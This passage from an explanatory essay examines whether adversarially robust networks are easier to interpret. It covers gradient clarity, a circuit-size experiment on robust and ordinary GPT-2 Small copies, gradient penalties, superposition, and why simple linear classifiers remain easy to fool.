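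*Trust but Verify* (2019) attributes vulnerability to the way classifiers reduce many input numbers to a few. Small changes across the whole input can then add up to a large change in the few numbers that determine the answer. This can happen in very simple classifiers, so it gives no reason to expect networks that are easier to understand to be more robust.

### Are robust networks easier to understand?

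The oldest evidence for a link comes from gradients, which measure how much a network's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradients tend to look like noise in ordinary networks, but in networks trained to resist attacks, the strongest gradients tend to follow features people can recognize in the picture. Bereska and colleagues cite several studies that found more interpretable features and closer agreement with human perception in networks trained this way.

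Training against attacks should make a network's gradients clearer, whatever happens to its internal algorithm. A network whose score depends heavily on pixels that look irrelevant is easy to fool with changes nobody notices, and this training penalizes that dependence. Clearer gradients show which parts of a picture matter, but not how the network uses them.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tested whether the algorithm also becomes simpler. Elimadi further trained two copies of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on the same text. One was trained normally, and the other partly against attacks on the numbers that represent each token. The same kind of attack then raised the robust copy's loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the ordinary copy.

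Both copies almost always completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. An autoencoder found 1,196 active features in the robust copy on this task and 1,612 in the ordinary one. Elimadi then looked for the circuit responsible, by keeping the most important of 32,491 connections and feeding the rest with values from a sentence in which the names were swapped. The number of connections needed depended on how much of the model's preference for the right name the circuit had to reproduce:

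| Preference reproduced | Ordinary copy | Robust copy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi tried only a limited set of circuit sizes, so the true minimums may be somewhat smaller. The pattern also appeared in other robust copies and with a second collection of text.

The last two rows matter most for certification, because a proof has to account for small effects. If the result holds more widely, training against attacks could make a network much easier to explain precisely. So far the evidence comes from one small model and one task that both copies do equally well. On a task about comparing years, the robust copy also needed a smaller circuit, but its score fell from 0.67 to 0.44, which might be why the circuit was smaller.

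Because Elimadi controlled the training, this is good evidence that robust training caused the simplification in this model. It doesn't show that simplifying a network would make it robust.

### Does making a network readable make it robust?

Some methods for producing clearer explanations also improve robustness, such as Ross and Doshi-Velez's addition of a penalty on large gradients to the training loss. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) cites this work as evidence that interpretability can help defend a network. Bereska and colleagues list similar results from smoothing the scores that explanations assign to pixels and from separating features.

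Penalizing gradients is also a direct defense, because it limits how fast the output changes with the input, much as the Lipschitz networks described earlier do. It also makes gradients less noisy. In this case, then, high sensitivity to small changes makes a network both easier to attack and harder to understand, but only through gradient-based explanations, which don't show what algorithm the network has learned. An explanation can also look clear and be wrong. *Explainability-Guided Defense* mentions that attackers can manipulate LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for scoring inputs.

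The late-2026 studies of individual neurons weaken the link further. Superposition can be the common cause only if it makes networks both hard to understand and easy to attack. If Cammarata is right that most neurons in ordinary language models have one main function, superposition obscures individual neurons less than researchers had thought. Attackers can still fool leading commercial models with small changes to pictures, so readable neurons evidently don't guarantee robustness. They don't rule out superposition either, because features spread over many neurons can still overlap.

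Attacking Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1, only one of which has readable neurons in its last layer, would be a useful test. If attacks fooled both equally often, readable neurons would have little to do with robustness. If the readable version were harder to fool, the cause might still be the changes to its design rather than its readability.

### Simple networks that are easy to fool

A linear classifier is about as easy to understand as a classifier can be. It computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and chooses a class according to whether the total is above or below zero. Linear models don't use superposition, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes. They also have a one-line certificate. If no input changes by more than ε, then

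change in score ≤ ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If a linear classifier has 1,000 inputs and its weights average 0.1 in absolute value, changing each input by 0.01 can move the score by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1. The attacker moves every input in its harmful direction, as in the earlier example of a weighted sum of pixels. If most scores are within 1 of zero, the attacker can flip most of the answers, even though nothing about the classifier is hidden. The spam filters that people fooled in 2004 were also linear.

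A classifier with 1,000 weights can be fully understood and still be vulnerable. Suppose every weight is 0.1 and the classifier tells day from night by adding up the brightness of the pixels. That sentence describes it completely, yet an attacker can still move its score by 1. Understanding the classifier makes the weakness easy to see and lets a developer calculate exactly which pictures are at risk, but removing the weakness requires a different classifier.

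The opposite case is a network protected by randomized smoothing. Its vote has a certified radius even if nobody can explain any of its millions of weights. Such a network may have a lot of superposition, which smoothing does not remove. Stevinson and colleagues argue that superposition is normal in widely used networks. ResNet-18, for instance, computes scores for 1,000 classes from only 512 numbers.
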